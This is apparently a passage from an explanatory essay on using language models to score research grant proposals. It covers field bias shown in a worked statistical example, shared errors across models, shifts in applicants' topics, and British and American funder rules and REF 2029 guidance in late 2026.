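| The departure is unfair. | A stated principle of fairness, and reasons to trust the standard |
| People should change how they use the model. | A comparison with the alternatives, and a judgement about the cost of each kind of mistake |

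Some claims don't depend on all those above them. A funder can have good reason to stop using a model without knowing whether pre-training caused the problem, although the cause matters to a developer who wants to fix it. A funder could also decide to stop using a fair model because applicants don't trust it.

### A funder's 0.3 points

Suppose a funder tries a model alongside its human reviewers for one round of applications, without acting on the model's scores. The model scores 200 virus projects and 200 survey projects on a scale of 1 to 6. The virus projects average 4.8 and the survey projects 4.5, with a standard deviation of 0.4 in each group. The standard error of the 0.3-point difference is 0.4 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.04, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.38.

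The funder may conclude that this model gave survey projects lower scores in this round and that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. This does not establish that the model is biased, because the survey projects could have been weaker.

The funder should next compare these averages with its reviewers' scores. If the reviewers gave virus projects an average of 4.3 and survey projects 4.2, the model's gap is 0.2 points wider than theirs. This figure is less certain than the 0.3, because models and reviewers often disagree about individual proposals. In the British data from Thelwall and colleagues, the difference between the model's score and the reviewers' average had a standard deviation of roughly 0.8, judging from the spread of each and the correlation between them. This gives a confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.36 for the 0.2 points. If the funder had tested only 50 projects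 of each kind, the interval would run from −0.11 to 0.51, and the funder could not rule out that the two gaps were equal.

The funder may now say that, relative to virus projects, the model scored survey projects about 0.2 points lower than its reviewers did. To see whether this matters, suppose the funder can afford 40 grants, all the scores follow bell curves, and the reviewers' scores have a standard deviation of 0.8:

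| Scores used to award 40 grants | Virus projects funded | Survey projects funded |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 32 | 8 |
| Model, with 0.2 points added to every survey project | 24 | 16 |
| Reviewers | 22 | 18 |

A departure of 0.2 points has such a large effect because the model's scores are close together. Adding the points back does not quite restore the reviewers' balance, because the remaining gap of 0.1 points is a larger share of the model's range than of the reviewers'. Even if the totals matched, the model and the reviewers might choose different surveys.

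Before correcting the scores, the funder should find out whether people who know survey methods reviewed the survey projects. It should also check whether the gap persists in another round and after rewording, and whether it affects the best survey projects, since only those have a realistic chance of a grant.

Even with perfect data, the funder would have to decide whether its reviewers' 0.1-point gap is acceptable and whether virus and survey projects should compete for the same money. Thelwall and colleagues note that a panel may consider the wider health of a field, for example by funding equal numbers of qualitative and quantitative proposals. The funder must also judge whether missing a real bias would be worse than correcting one that doesn't exist, which determines how much evidence it needs before acting.

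Thelwall and colleagues point out that British funding councils currently leave most of the choice to academic reviewers and panels. Using a model transfers some or all of that responsibility to the council, which should therefore monitor the model for biases and unintended effects.

### When one model replaces many reviewers

Many reviewers' leanings partly cancel out, which cannot happen when a single model makes every judgement. Using different models at different funders would help only to the extent that the models' errors differ.

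Kim and colleagues tested whether different models make similar errors by having 20 models rate how well 60 résumés suited 30 jobs. They measured each model's error as the difference between its rating and a human's. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors correlated at about 0.65. This figure may overstate how similar the models' errors are, because a mistaken human rating makes both models appear wrong in the same direction.

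The researchers then simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms had random and independent preferences, 0.75<sup>20</sup>, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model and followed the same ranking, 75% would get none.

Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, in which case every firm was right to reject them. Research funders also have different aims, so their decisions should overlap less than those of the simulated firms. But if a survey team loses a grant because of a bias that many models share, applying elsewhere is less likely to help. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) reports that post-training may make different models' hiring biases more alike, particularly those related to age, and argues that testing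 each model separately is not enough.

A funder might ask a second model to check the first one's verdicts. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges tend to overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have made the same mistake. If both of the funder's models underrate surveys, the second may approve the first one's low scores.

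Researchers may also change what they study. In the funder's example, the model's scores give a virus project a 16% chance of a grant and a survey project a 4% chance, so a team able to do either has a strong reason to choose the virus project. If many survey teams switched, the funder would receive fewer survey proposals and might mistake the decline for a loss of scientific interest.

Some evidence suggests that proposals move towards familiar topics when applicants write with models. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, studied proposals from two large American universities and public awards from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They estimated how much of each abstract a model had modified, then measured how much the abstract differed from work the same agency had funded the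 year before. They ranked abstracts by this difference, from 0 (most familiar) to 100 (most distinctive).

For the same investigator, moving from low to high model use was associated with a drop of about five places in this ranking for NSF awards and four for NIH awards. Having a model rewrite abstracts from 2021 barely changed their distinctiveness, so the shift probably concerns the ideas as well as the wording. Qian and colleagues stress that they have not shown that model use caused the drop. An investigator might, for instance, rely more on a model when writing a routine proposal. The same increase in model use was also associated with a chance of funding about four percentage points higher at the NIH, but not clearly with any change at the NSF. If applicants already benefit from staying close to recently funded work, a model judge that prefers familiar topics could strengthen their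 incentive to do so.

### Biases that models might reduce

Human reviewers have biases too, and a model could reduce some of them. Thelwall notes that experts who lack time may rely on shortcuts such as the reputation of an author or journal. A funder can remove names and journals from what a model reads, and can test it on thousands of altered proposals, more than a human panel would agree to score. If a model's bias is stable, the funder can measure it and adjust the scores, whereas a panel's bias may change with its membership.

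Models might help most as a second opinion. Specialists tend to be harsher reviewers, so a proposal that no specialist reviews has an advantage. A panel could look again at such a proposal if its judgement differs greatly from a model's. Thelwall and colleagues also suggest using models to find proposals that all the reviewers may have misjudged.

They suggest, more tentatively, that models might replace the lotteries some funders use to choose among proposals that have passed an initial review. If the model's scores agree at all with expert judgement, its choices should be better than random ones on average. But a lottery gives every remaining proposal the same chance, whatever its field. A funder that replaced it with a biased model would gain a little accuracy but introduce a field bias at a stage that had none.

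### The rules in late 2026

Seven British funders, including the Royal Society, Cancer Research UK and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), have agreed to the Research Funders Policy Group's *Funders joint statement*, revised in June 2026. Under the statement, funders may use secure tools to process applications, but they do not use generative AI to make funding decisions. Reviewers must not enter confidential applications into generative AI tools to develop their reviews.

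UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment*, as it stood in July 2026, allows reviewers and panellists to use generative AI only to improve the language of their reviews. They may not enter any part of the application into the tool or ask it to understand, summarise or evaluate the application's content. The *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance* for a British government scheme bars reviewers from using generative AI to prepare reviews.

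The joint statement and UKRI's policy both mention bias as a risk, but neither requires a funder to check whether a tool treats fields differently. The Innovation Research Caucus's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Evaluation* (2025) supports using models for administrative tasks such as pre-screening and classifying applications, but not for peer review or final decisions. Pre-screening can still eliminate an application, as it does at the "la Caixa" Foundation when two evaluators confirm a model's flag, so a funder that uses models only for pre-screening should still test them for field bias.

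American agencies have also issued rules for applicants. According to Qian and colleagues, the NIH announced in July 2025 that it would not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicants' own work, and the NSF encourages applicants to disclose their use of generative AI.

Publishers' rules for reviewers resemble those of the British funders. The careers site Academic Jobs reports that the scientific publisher Elsevier tells reviewers not to upload any part of a manuscript to an AI tool. Reviewers may use AI to improve their language or search for background literature if they keep the manuscript confidential, and they must disclose any use beyond basic grammar and spelling checks.

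The next Research Excellence Framework, REF 2029, will also rely on human judgement. The team that runs it says the results will inform the allocation of about £2 billion a year (REF 2029, 2026). The team published the final guidance on 11 November 2026, and *Final REF 2029 guidance arrives* (Roberts, 2026) explains that the exercise will use AI only for internal administration. The two science panels and one part of the social science panel will use citation data, but the arts and humanities panel will not. The exercise could eventually treat model scores the same way, using them only in fields where they prove reliable.

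Times Higher Education's *Most academics strongly opposed to using AI in REF 2029* (2025) describes a study which found that most academics opposed the use of generative AI in the REF, with particularly strong opposition in the humanities. The study also found that some universities already used it to assess the quality of their research. A model could therefore influence which work a university submits, even if no REF panel ever uses one.

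Catriona Firth of Research England, one of the bodies that run the REF, said in December 2026 that the exercise was "not the place to experiment" with AI, given the money at stake. She added in Times Higher Education's *REF ‘not the place’ to experiment with AI assessment* (2026) that the exercise after 2029 would not adopt anything radically different without testing it first. Researchers would need the panels' scores for individual articles to test a model field by field, but the organisers destroyed those scores after the 2021 exercise.
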